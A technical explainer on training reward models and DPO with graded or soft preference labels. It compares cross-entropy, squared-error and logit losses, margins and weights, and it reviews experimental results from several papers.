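1. Take a fine and a coarse way of labelling the same pairs. The fine label is a "hierarchical expectation" of the coarse one if randomising the fine label can produce the coarse one without changing its average. For example, a label of 0.7 becomes a binary vote by tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7. Under the unbiasedness condition, any graded label stands in this relation to a binary vote, and the exact preference probability stands in it to every other label.

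2. Measure how easily a family of models can fit noise. Give each of the n training pairs a random sign, multiply its loss by that sign, and find the model in the family with the largest total. The average of this maximum over random signs and datasets, divided by n, is the Rademacher complexity.

3. Hold the signs fixed. For any one model, the total is a linear function of the labels, because the loss is. The maximum of many linear functions is convex.

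4. By Jensen's inequality, adding noise with mean zero to the input of a convex function can raise its average value but not lower it. A coarse label is a fine label plus such noise, so the complexity is at least as high with coarse labels.

5. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most twice the complexity plus √(log(1/δ)/n). Finer labels therefore make this guarantee tighter, or at worst leave it unchanged.

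The same reasoning covers DPO and the hinge loss, since both are linear in the label. It doesn't show how large the benefit is, and a tighter upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Such bounds are usually very loose for large neural networks.

The argument also depends on the labels being right on average. Liu and colleagues discuss the case in which a trained model supplies the labels for a second model. Using the first model's probabilities instead of votes sampled from them reduces the variance, but any error in the probabilities adds a bias that finer labels do not remove. For an overconfident AI judge, that bias could easily matter more than the variance.

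### Experiments with simulated labels

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public dataset of 77,016 preference pairs. They scored both outputs in each pair with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and took sigmoid(gap/T) as the exact preference probability, where gap is the difference between the two scores and T = 20/3. From this probability they drew three coarser labels with the same average: a binary vote, a three-level label (0, 0.5 or 1) and a five-level label (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1). They trained reward models from two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times on each type of label. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly on 1,024 held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

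| Training labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Binary vote | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

The differences are clear on RewardBench, but on the held-out pairs they are about the size of the variation between runs. Most of the gain on RewardBench comes from adding a middle grade to the two-level label, which raises the score by about 3.5 points for each model. Replacing the three levels with the exact probability adds another 1.8 points for Llama and 1.2 for Gemma.

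For Llama, the cross-entropy against the exact labels fell only from 0.5736 with binary votes to 0.5711 with exact labels. Most of this loss is probably the labels' own entropy, so the small drop could still be a sizeable part of the avoidable error.

Llama also improved with the hinge loss, from 75.8% with binary votes to 78.0% with exact labels. The hinge loss has the same target for every label between 0.5 and 1, so this gain can't come from learning the exact strength of each preference. It more likely comes from less noise about which output is better.

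Two design choices probably make the benefit look larger than it would be in practice. One is the value of T. The reward model's raw probabilities were concentrated near 1, and the researchers divided the gaps by 20/3 to move the peak to between 0.6 and 0.7, partly because people often express only weak preferences in other datasets. A gap of 6.67 then gives a label of 0.73 instead of 0.999. At 0.999, a sampled vote almost always agrees with the label, so a soft label would have little noise to remove.

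The other is that the binary labels were random votes. For a pair with an exact label of 0.65, the vote goes against the better-scoring output 35% of the time. Many real datasets record a majority verdict or an annotator's considered choice, and those labels would contradict the reward model less often. The experiment is a fair test of the theory, but a developer deciding whether to replace majority labels with soft ones needs a different comparison.

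In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs with three-level labels and varied the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

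Training only on ties fails because giving every output the same score minimises the loss. Smaller shares of ties slightly improve accuracy on the held-out pairs but have no consistent effect on RewardBench, where both models did worse when half the training pairs were ties than when none were.

Ties had a much larger effect on the predicted probabilities. Without them, the cross-entropy on held-out pairs was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, far worse than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts 0.5, even though both models ranked over 92% of the pairs correctly. With a quarter of ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. (The figure of 0.33 is so far below the 0.57 that Llama reached in the first experiment that the researchers probably measured it against different labels.)

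The sampling procedure explains the extreme losses. A pair with an exact label above 0.5 receives either 0.5 or 1, never 0. Removing the ties therefore leaves only labels that agree with the large reward model, and nothing keeps the scores finite. This selection also breaks the unbiasedness condition, so the experiment doesn't test the theory, but it does show that a model can rank outputs well while its probabilities are badly wrong, and that even a crude middle grade can prevent much of this error.

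### DPO as one matched set

The relation between cross-entropy and the sigmoid extends to the KL penalty in DPO. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, point out that all three come from log-loss. The connection is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function φ lies above its tangent:

D(q, p) = φ(q) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(q − p)

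Every proper loss has such a divergence, which is the expected loss minus its minimum. For log-loss, φ is the negative entropy and the divergence is the KL divergence. DPO uses the KL divergence both between the label and the predicted preference and between the trained model and the reference model.

Zhou and colleagues then let each part of DPO vary separately. One proper loss defines the penalty for moving away from the reference model, an increasing function F converts score differences into preference probabilities, and another proper loss fits those probabilities to the data. The term that depends only on the prompt still cancels, as Z(x) does in DPO. The sum F(s) + F(−s) may be less than 1, which allows for judges who decline to choose.

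If F is the inverse of the fitting loss's canonical link, the fitting loss and F again form a matched set. The link is easy to compute, because it equals ℓ₀(p) − ℓ₁(p). For log-loss this is −log(1 − p) + log p, the logit. Other losses give other sets, shown here with their scale constants set to 1:

| Fitting loss | Probability for score difference s | Target s for q = 0.7 | Target s for q = 0.99 | Target s for q = 1 |
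|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | sigmoid(s) | 0.85 | 4.60 | infinite |
| Squared error | (1 + s)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Matushita loss | ½(1 + s/√(s² + 1)) | 0.44 | 4.92 | infinite |

In each row, the gradient with respect to s is p − q. But the same vote leads to different scores under different links, so a score difference can be interpreted only if the link is known.

With more than two possible outcomes, log-loss is the only proper loss, up to constants, for which the loss on an outcome depends on that outcome's probability alone. This is convenient for a language model, which has far too many possible outputs to sum over. Zhou and colleagues describe a way to avoid computing that sum with other losses. They add up a two-outcome loss over all outputs, so that the terms for outputs outside the pair cancel in the score difference.

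Zhou and colleagues' main theorem removes the requirement that the parts match. For any training loss that is strictly increasing in −s and any strictly increasing F, some strictly proper loss connects the two. The training loss doesn't have to be convex, and they conclude that developers can choose it without committing to the Bradley-Terry model or any other particular model of human choice.

Graded labels leave less freedom than this suggests. Suppose a developer uses a loss g(s) for a win and g(−s) for a loss, so that the loss for a soft label is qg(s) + (1 − q)g(−s). Setting the derivative to zero gives

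q = g′(−s) / (g′(s) + g′(−s))

The function g alone then determines which probability a fitted score represents. Reid and Williamson derive this formula for symmetric losses and note that any other conversion would be inconsistent. With the exponential loss g(s) = e^(−s), for example, the target is half the logit. The seven-to-three vote gives s = 0.42, and applying the ordinary sigmoid to that score would give 0.60 instead of 0.7.

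Zhou and colleagues tested a non-convex loss in what they call a toy experiment. The loss equals e^(−s) when s is at least log(2/a) and a − (a²/4)eˢ below that, so it never exceeds a, even on a badly misranked pair. They trained Gemma 2 2B with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then compared the model's answers to prompts from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with those of a model trained on the plain exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the model trained on the non-convex loss won 44.6% of comparisons with a = 10, 54.5% with a = 6 and 53.0% with a = 3. The experiment shows that a non-convex loss can train a usable model, but not that it improves on DPO, whose log-loss was not tested.

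With a non-convex loss, a graded label can also lose its finite target. For the loss from this experiment, the minimum disappears once the odds q/(1 − q) exceed a²/4. At a = 3 the limit is 2.25, and the odds of the seven-to-three vote are 2.33. The expected loss then keeps falling towards 0.9 as s grows, so the score grows without bound, as it does with a binary label, despite the three dissenting votes. This cannot happen with a convex loss that decreases in s and stays above zero, because the loss from the dissenting votes eventually grows at least in proportion to s.

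## Fitting the label on the probability scale or the logit scale

Cross-entropy compares the label q with the predicted probability p, and its gradient with respect to the score difference s is p − q. For a label such as 0.7, it seems just as natural to use the squared error between the prediction and the label, (p − q)², or between the score difference and the label's logit, (s − logit(q))². For a single exact label strictly between 0 and 1, all three losses are lowest at s = logit(q). The choice still matters because real labels are noisy and a network cannot fit every pair exactly.

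### Three gradients for one label

The squared error on probabilities is the formula behind the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts. By the chain rule, its slope in s is 2(p − q) times the slope of the sigmoid:

d/ds (p − q)² = 2(p − q) × p(1 − p)

The squared error on logits is a parabola in s, so its slope is a straight line:

d/ds (s − logit q)² = 2(s − logit q)

For the seven-to-three vote, with q = 0.7 and logit q = 0.847, the gradients are:

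| Score difference s | Predicted probability p | Cross-entropy | Squared error on probabilities | Squared error on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | −0.70 | −0.003 | −13.7 |
| −3 | 0.047 | −0.65 | −0.059 | −7.7 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.20 | −0.100 | −1.7 |
| 0.847 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.25 | 0.023 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 10.3 |

Changing the learning rate can offset a constant factor between two columns, so how the gradient changes within each column matters more than its overall size. From s = 0 to s = −6, the cross-entropy gradient grows by a factor of 3.5 and the logit gradient by a factor of 8, while the gradient of the squared error on probabilities shrinks by a factor of 29.

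### Saturation

At s = −6, the model gives the first answer about a 0.25% chance of being preferred, although 70% of the judges preferred it. This is the worst prediction in the table, yet the squared error on probabilities barely corrects it. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so a small change in s hardly changes p or the error. This is called saturation. If training could adjust s directly in small steps, moving from −6 to 0 would take about 27 times as many steps with this loss as with cross-entropy. The logit loss would take about a tenth as many steps as cross-entropy.

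Saturation also makes the loss non-convex. The loss is convex between its two steepest points, p = (1 + q ± √(1 − q + q²))/3, and concave outside them. For q = 0.7, these points are at s = −0.99 and s = 1.84, and the loss levels off at 0.49 on the left and 0.09 on the right. The loss for a single pair still has only one minimum. But when one weight in the model affects several scores by different amounts, the sum of such losses can have several minima, and training may settle in a poor one. Cross-entropy avoids this if the scores are linear in the weights. For a deep network, neither loss is convex in the weights, so in practice the two differ mainly in speed.

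Saturation is less of a risk in DPO than the table might suggest, because every pair starts at s = 0, where the gradients of the two losses differ only by a factor of two. A pair reaches s = −6 only if training on other pairs moves it there.

A weak gradient is an advantage when the label is wrong. In the study-advice pair from Anthropic's data, the reward models scored the recorded winner 5.86 below the loser. For a model that predicts the same gap, cross-entropy on the recorded win gives a gradient of magnitude 0.997, while squared error on probabilities gives 0.006. But the squared-error gradient is just as weak when the label is right and the prediction is wrong, so the model also learns little from the pairs it has most to learn from.

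### Labels near 0 and 1

Fitting on the logit scale causes problems when labels are close to 0 or 1. The target for s is 2.2 for a label of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99, 6.9 for 0.999 and infinite for 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the target as far as going from 0.5 to 0.91, though few sources of labels are accurate enough to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999. At s = 0, the gradient with respect to s is about eight times as large for a label of 0.999 as for a label of 0.7, compared with 2.5 times as large under cross-entropy.

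The same difference appears close to the target, where it decides how a network compromises between pairs it cannot all fit. If s misses the target by a small amount δ, the excess loss is about:

- ½q(1 − q)δ² for cross-entropy
- q²(1 − q)²δ² for the squared error on probabilities
- δ² for the squared error on logits

With cross-entropy, a logit error at q = 0.99 adds 25 times less to the loss than an equal error at q = 0.5. With squared error on probabilities, it adds about 640 times less. The logit loss weights the two errors equally. Equal weighting makes sense if a later stage uses the scores themselves and large gaps between them matter. If the aim is to predict preferences, it uses much of the network's capacity on differences that hardly affect the predictions.

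A label of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit, so the developer has to clip it, replacing anything below a small number ε with ε and anything above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. This is no rare case, since small panels of judges are often unanimous. Suppose that the true share is 0.7 and three judges vote on each of many similar pairs. They all choose the first answer 34% of the time and all choose the second 3% of the time. If the network gives these pairs a common score, the logit loss sets it to the average clipped logit, which depends heavily on ε:

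| Clipping value ε | Fitted score | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 2.36 | 0.91 |

The result at ε = 0.1 happens to be correct for these numbers. Cross-entropy gives 0.7 without clipping, because its gradient stays finite even when the label is 1.

A gentler remedy than clipping, used by statisticians, is to add half a vote to each side before taking the logit. If k of M judges prefer the first answer, the target becomes log((k + ½)/(M − k + ½)). When all ten of ten judges prefer the first answer, the target is 3.04 instead of infinity. If the true share preferring the first answer is 0.7, the correct logit is 0.847. The average target is 0.850 with ten judges and 0.744 with three, and the latter corresponds to a probability of 0.68. The correction works well for panels of moderate size but is less accurate for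 most preference datasets, which have few votes per pair.

### Noisy labels

Even without clipping, the logit loss gives biased results whenever labels vary around the true share. Suppose two similar pairs, which the network scores alike, both have a true share of 0.7 but are labeled 0.5 and 0.9. The logits of these labels are 0 and 2.197. The logit loss is lowest at their average, 1.099, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Squared error on probabilities and cross-entropy are both lowest at the average label, 0.7.

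The reason is visible in the gradients. In cross-entropy and in the squared error on probabilities, the label enters only through p − q, so the errors of many labels cancel if the labels are right on average. In the logit loss it enters through logit q, a curve that steepens towards 0 and 1, and errors towards the extremes therefore count for more. For small errors with standard deviation σ, the fitted score is too large by about

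σ²(2q − 1) / (2q²(1 − q)²)

This error is zero at q = 0.5, grows quickly as q approaches 0 or 1, and always exaggerates the preference. More data does not help, because the fit converges on the wrong value.

That argument assumes that errors cancel on the probability scale, as they do for votes, but errors in a model's output may cancel on the logit scale instead. If position bias shifts an AI judge's log-odds by a constant, only the logit loss recovers the unbiased judgement from the labels for both orders of the pair. Similarly, if two reward models score a pair with gaps of 0 and 6, the average gap of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95, but the average of their two probabilities is 0.75. The probability scale is therefore better for human votes, while the logit scale is a reasonable choice for a trained model's scores.

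### Logit matching in distillation

The same choice arises in knowledge distillation, which trains a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean proposed fitting the student's probabilities to the teacher's with cross-entropy, after dividing both networks' logits by a temperature T. This division moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1. They showed that as T grows, the method approaches matching the logits directly.

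With two outcomes the proof is short. Let v be the teacher's score difference and s the student's. The gradient of the cross-entropy in s is

(1/T) × (sigmoid(s/T) − sigmoid(v/T))

When T is large, s/T and v/T are close to zero, where the sigmoid is nearly a straight line with slope ¼. The gradient is then approximately (s − v)/(4T²), which is proportional to the gradient of (s − v)².

Suppose that the student's logit is s = 2 on two pairs, for which the teacher's logits are v = 4 and v = 8. At T = 1, the gradients are −0.10 and −0.12, so the two targets have almost the same effect on the student. At T = 20, the second gradient is about three times the first, as in logit matching, where the errors are 2 and 6. Raising the temperature thus moves the loss continuously from the probability scale toward the logit scale. A low temperature has the advantage of reducing the effect of differences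 among large gaps. In a reward model trained on binary labels, these differences partly reflect the length of training.

Distillation divides both the teacher's and the student's scores by the temperature T, so the student's target is still v. Liu and colleagues divided only the gaps used to compute their labels by 20/3, which shrinks the target for s by the same factor.

### Score gaps converted to probabilities

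When a label begins as a gap between two ratings, a developer can convert the gap to a probability or match it directly. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, chose to convert it. For a gap m in favour of the first output, the label is

q = sigmoid(γm)

where γ (gamma) is a positive constant. They fit this label with cross-entropy, using either the score of a reward model or the implicit reward in DPO. The loss is lowest at s = γm, so γ acts as an exchange rate between rating points and units of score.

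They tested the method on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated answers from 1 to 10, and the training set had about 61,000 pairs. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains replies to Reddit posts, with scores based on readers' upvotes minus downvotes. From this they drew 55,000 pairs, spread evenly over small and large gaps. They tuned γ for validation accuracy, separately for each dataset and model size:

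| Dataset and model | γ | Label for a gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Gemma 2B | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma 7B | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Reddit, Gemma 2B | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Reddit, Gemma 7B | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

A one-point lead in GPT-4's ratings became a label of 0.90 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger one, so these labels too are training settings and not estimated shares of judges. In the Reddit data, the widest quarter of the score gaps runs from 27 to 43,000 votes. At γ = 0.3, the labels for these pairs all exceed 0.999 and are practically binary, so the grading mainly affects the closer pairs. The raw gap also does not reflect how many people voted. One pair in the data, with scores of 142 and 140, receives the same label as a pair with scores of 3 and 1.

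Kim, Seo and colleagues compared the resulting language models with ones trained by ordinary DPO on MT-bench, a set of 160 questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10:

| Model and training data | Binary labels (DPO) | Graded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit | 5.13 | 5.57 |
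| Gemma 7B, Reddit | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are much larger on the Reddit data, where a narrow lead in votes is weak evidence of quality. Gemma 7B scored 6.84 before preference training, and training on Reddit data lowered that score with binary labels but raised it with graded ones. Graded labels also improved accuracy in ranking answers on RewardBench, from 73.0% to 75.6% for the implicit reward of Gemma 7B and from 73.3% to 74.6% for a separate reward model of the same size.

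Two further comparisons on UltraFeedback test whether the grading itself causes the improvement. Giving every pair the same soft label, 0.9 or 0.8, lowered the MT-bench score of Gemma 7B to 7.12, so softness alone does not explain the improvement. Keeping binary labels but dropping the 6% of pairs with equal ratings lowered the score to 6.93. Dropping more of the close pairs gave scores of 7.03 and 7.07.

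The result for the 6% of pairs casts some doubt on the UltraFeedback gains. Those pairs have a recorded winner but no difference in rating, so removing them should have done little harm. If such a small change can move the score by 0.47, a gain of 0.13 could easily be noise. The researchers also reported each model's best checkpoint on MT-bench, which makes small differences on that benchmark even less reliable. The gain of 0.74 on Reddit is harder to attribute to chance.

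### Score gaps matched directly

A developer who already has a reward model can skip the conversion to probabilities. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the language model so that its implicit reward difference matches the gap between the reward model's scores:

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh)²

This loss is the squared error on logits, with the reward gap as the target. It doesn't require a record of which output won, so developers can apply it to any two outputs that the reward model can score. They can also compute all the scores once, before training starts.

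With γ = 1 and the same gaps, margin matching has the same target, βh = m, but the two losses weight errors differently. Suppose one pair has a target of 8 and a current score difference of 4, while another has a target of 1 and a score difference of −3. Both miss by 4, so the squared loss gives them gradients of equal size. The cross-entropy gradient has size 0.02 for the first pair, which the model already ranks correctly, and 0.68 for the second, which it ranks the wrong way round.

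Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising the squared loss also solves the original reinforcement learning problem if the training pairs cover every prompt and every possible output. If the loss is zero on all pairs, the implicit reward equals r plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term disappears when the probabilities are normalised to sum to 1, which leaves π\*, the optimal policy in the DPO derivation. The proof does not require r to come from a Bradley-Terry model.

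The guarantee is weaker for real datasets, which cover a tiny fraction of possible outputs. The loss on a pair constrains only the ratio between two likelihoods, so both can fall while the model moves probability to outputs outside the data. Fisch and colleagues show that DPO permits an extreme form of this. When no output appears in more than one pair, a model can minimise the DPO loss by giving every loser zero probability and every winner any positive probability, however small. Distillation removes the infinite target but does not by itself keep the winner's likelihood from falling. To address this, they propose a "pessimistic" version, which adds a penalty when the model assigns low likelihood to outputs that the reference model would often produce.

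Their main experiment tested what happens when preference data have a misleading correlation with length. It had four steps:

1. Train an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and replace all the human labels with its verdicts.
2. Select 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary wins a chosen fraction of the time, from 20% to 80%. In the relabelled data as a whole, the longer summary won 61% of the pairs with a clear difference in length.
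3. Train a new reward model on the selected pairs and distil it into a language model. Train other language models on the same pairs with DPO and with the identity objective of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.
4. Score new summaries from each model with the oracle.

When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the distilled models scored significantly higher than both alternatives (p < 0.01). Plain distillation from one reward model did best when longer summaries won more than 60% of the time. When they won least often, distillation from an ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases, did best. For each batch, the language model matched whichever of the five was closest to its current implicit reward. Adding the pessimistic penalty to DPO without distillation brought no comparable benefit.

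The setting favours distillation in two ways. First, the ensemble was built around length, the bias being tested, whereas an ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run gave no improvement. Second, the labels came from a reward model, and a reward model can probably imitate another reward model more easily than it can imitate people.

The advantage over DPO nearly vanished on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no artificial bias added. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the distilled model and the DPO model each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons. The ensemble version beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%. Fisch and colleagues describe the gains on unbiased data as modest but consistent, which overstates a tie and a lead of under three points.

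Reward-gap regression also works on outputs that the model generates during training. *REBEL* (2024) reduces reinforcement learning to a series of such regressions, each on newly collected data. It reports results that match and sometimes exceed those of more complex methods, for both language models and image generators. It leaves open whether another loss would do better than the squared error. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places DPO and several related methods in a common framework to study the loss separately from other choices, such as the number of responses per prompt and whether the reward is implicit or explicit.

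### Weighting pairs through the loss

Cross-entropy and squared error on probabilities have the same target for noisy labels but weight pairs differently. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) develops a family of losses with this property, called Bregman preference optimization, which uses odds instead of probabilities. Let R = e^(−s) be the model's odds against the recorded winner. If a share q of judges prefers that output, the correct value of R is (1 − q)/q.

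Any smooth, strictly convex function φ defines a Bregman divergence between the correct odds and R. The correct odds are unknown, but they enter the divergence in only one term that depends on the model, where they multiply φ′(R). Averaged over the recorded wins, this factor converts an average over wins into an average over losses, and a loss is simply a win with the two outputs swapped. The loss for a recorded win therefore needs only R:

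Rφ′(R) − φ(R) − φ′(1/R)

Choosing φ(R) = ½(R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)) gives log(1 + R), the DPO loss. Choosing φ(R) = 1/(2(1 + R)) gives the squared error on probabilities, apart from a constant. Kim, Bae and colleagues prove that every loss in the family has the same optimal policy if the model is flexible enough to reach it.

As with other proper losses, the gradient in s for a soft label is p − q times a positive weight that does not depend on the label, and φ determines only this weight. The researchers' own proposal, scaled Basu's power divergence, has a parameter λ (lambda) that sets how much weight goes to confident predictions. They scale it to match DPO at s = 0:

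| Loss | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Cross-entropy (DPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled power loss, λ = −0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Scaled power loss, λ = 0 | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| Scaled power loss, λ = 1 | 1 | 22.5 | 2,475 |

The squared error on logits does not belong to this family, because its gradient cannot be written as p − q times a weight independent of the label. But the loss with λ = 0 comes close to combining the strengths of both scales. Near the target, a given error in s produces the same gradient for every label, as with the logit loss, but labels of 0.5 and 0.9 still average to a prediction of 0.7. Far from the target, however, its gradient is even steeper than that of the logit loss. For q = 0.7 and s = −6, it is −71, compared with −13.7 for the logit loss.

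On binary labels, these weights strengthen the drift towards large scores. At s = 5, a recorded win still pushes s up with a force of 0.0067 under DPO, 0.25 with λ = 0 and 37 with λ = 1. Kim, Bae and colleagues found that larger values of λ spread the score differences more widely. They think this contributes to their results.

All their experiments used binary labels. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The model's answers won 48.5% of these comparisons when it was trained with DPO and 57.0% with the scaled power loss, which also made the answers more varied. On Reddit summaries, with the larger model GPT-J, the win rate rose from 47.0% to 61.0%. They also added the new loss to SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. This raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted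 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 55.9%.

The dialogue results are less decisive than they look. All the reported win rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 comparisons each and a standard error of around 3.5 points. The unscaled version of the power loss had a win rate of only 51.0%. For the same λ, its gradient differs from the scaled version's only by a constant factor, so part of the improvement may come from a better step size rather than the new weighting of pairs.

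## Reward models trained on ratings of preference strength

According to Lambert, most developers who collect strength ratings such as "slightly better" keep only the winner, and no way of using the grades has become standard. Those who use the grades have mostly modified the binary loss by subtracting a margin from the score difference, multiplying the loss by a weight, or replacing the label with an assigned probability. A fourth approach, ordinal regression, learns from the data how large a score difference each grade represents.

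The table compares the three modifications for a pair in which y₁ won. Each cell lists the numbers for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", in that order.

| Method | Loss | Gradient at s = 0 | Target for s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | −log sigmoid(s) | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | infinite |
| Margin m = 1, 2, 3 | −log sigmoid(s − m) | −0.73, −0.88, −0.95 | infinite |
| Weight w = 1, 2, 3 | −w log sigmoid(s) | −0.50, −1.00, −1.50 | infinite |
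| Soft label q = 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) | −0.25, −0.35, −0.45 | 1.10, 1.73, 2.94 |

All three make training push harder on strong preferences, but only the soft label gives a single pair a finite target.

### A margin inside the sigmoid

Meta introduced the margin in *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators marked the response they chose as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure", and the researchers assigned these grades margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They also tried smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

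Subtracting the margin m from s shifts the binary loss curve to the right by m. The gradient with respect to s is −sigmoid(m − s), so at s = 3 its magnitude is 0.5 for a pair with a margin of 3, compared with 0.05 for a pair with a binary label. The loss keeps falling after s passes m, so training still pushes s higher.

If judges disagree, s settles at a finite value, but the margin inflates it. Suppose all ten judges in the running example use the same grade, but seven prefer the first answer and three prefer the second. The combined loss is lowest at s = 1.43 with a margin of 1, and at s = 3.29 with a margin of 3. The sigmoid turns these values into preference probabilities of 0.81 and 0.96, instead of 0.7, the share of judges who preferred the first answer.

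Meta's researchers measured how often the helpfulness reward model picked the response that annotators preferred:

| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

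The average gain was about half a point, mostly from the clearest pairs. The margin also pushed the model's scores towards two extremes, especially when the margin was large. The researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in scores and recommended work on calibration. Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the benefit diminished as the dataset grew.

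### A weight on the loss

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the binary loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair in the dataset three times. The weights change the target difference in reward only when judges disagree and their votes have different weights. If seven judges prefer the first answer and three prefer the second, equal weights leave the target at 0.847, the log-odds of a 7 to 3 vote. But if the seven find the first answer slightly better and the three find the second much better, the weights add up to 7 against 9. The fitted probability that the first answer is better is then 7/16, or 0.44, which reverses the majority.

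Weights and margins act on different pairs. These are the gradients for a pair graded "much better":

| Score difference s | Binary label | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.95 | −1.00 | −2.86 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.95 | −1.50 |
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.88 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

The weight corrects bad mistakes more strongly, while the margin keeps widening gaps that already favor the winner. Wang and colleagues note that with a margin of 3, the loss is still 2.13 when the model correctly prefers the winner by 1, and suggest that this could drive the model away from a correct prediction. The gradient still increases s for that pair, so any harm must come from changes to the shared network parameters that worsen predictions for other pairs. Wang and colleagues also expect the weight to reduce the effect of annotation errors, which are probably more common among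 slight preferences.

They tested the three losses by training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for one pass over 6,766 pairs. Some runs started from the language model itself and others from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 on RewardBench:

| Loss | From the language model | From the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
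| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Only the weighted loss outperformed the rating model. The evidence for this is modest because the researchers tried three learning rates and reported whichever of up to four checkpoints scored highest on RewardBench itself. The advantage also largely disappeared when they applied the same losses to DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, the binary, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of nearly three points.

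### Assigned soft labels

Apple's 2024 foundation models converted grades into soft labels, according to Afsharrad and colleagues. With the example labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for a four-level scale, cross-entropy is lowest at s = 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, respectively. If a "slightly better" pair with a label of 0.75 is already at s = 3, the loss lowers s with a gradient of magnitude 0.20, while a loss with a margin or a weight would still raise it.

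This restraint helps only if the labels are roughly right. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's report on the following generation, states that human graders' preferences differ on about 20% to 30% of the data. If that is the rate at which two graders disagree, it corresponds to typical vote shares of 0.82 to 0.89, which are within the range of the example labels. The final helpfulness model in *Llama 2* chose the annotators' preferred response in 80.7%, 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7% of pairs, from the strongest grade to the weakest. These figures confirm that stronger grades go with more predictable winners, but they cannot establish that the example labels are too high, because the model's mistakes also lower them.

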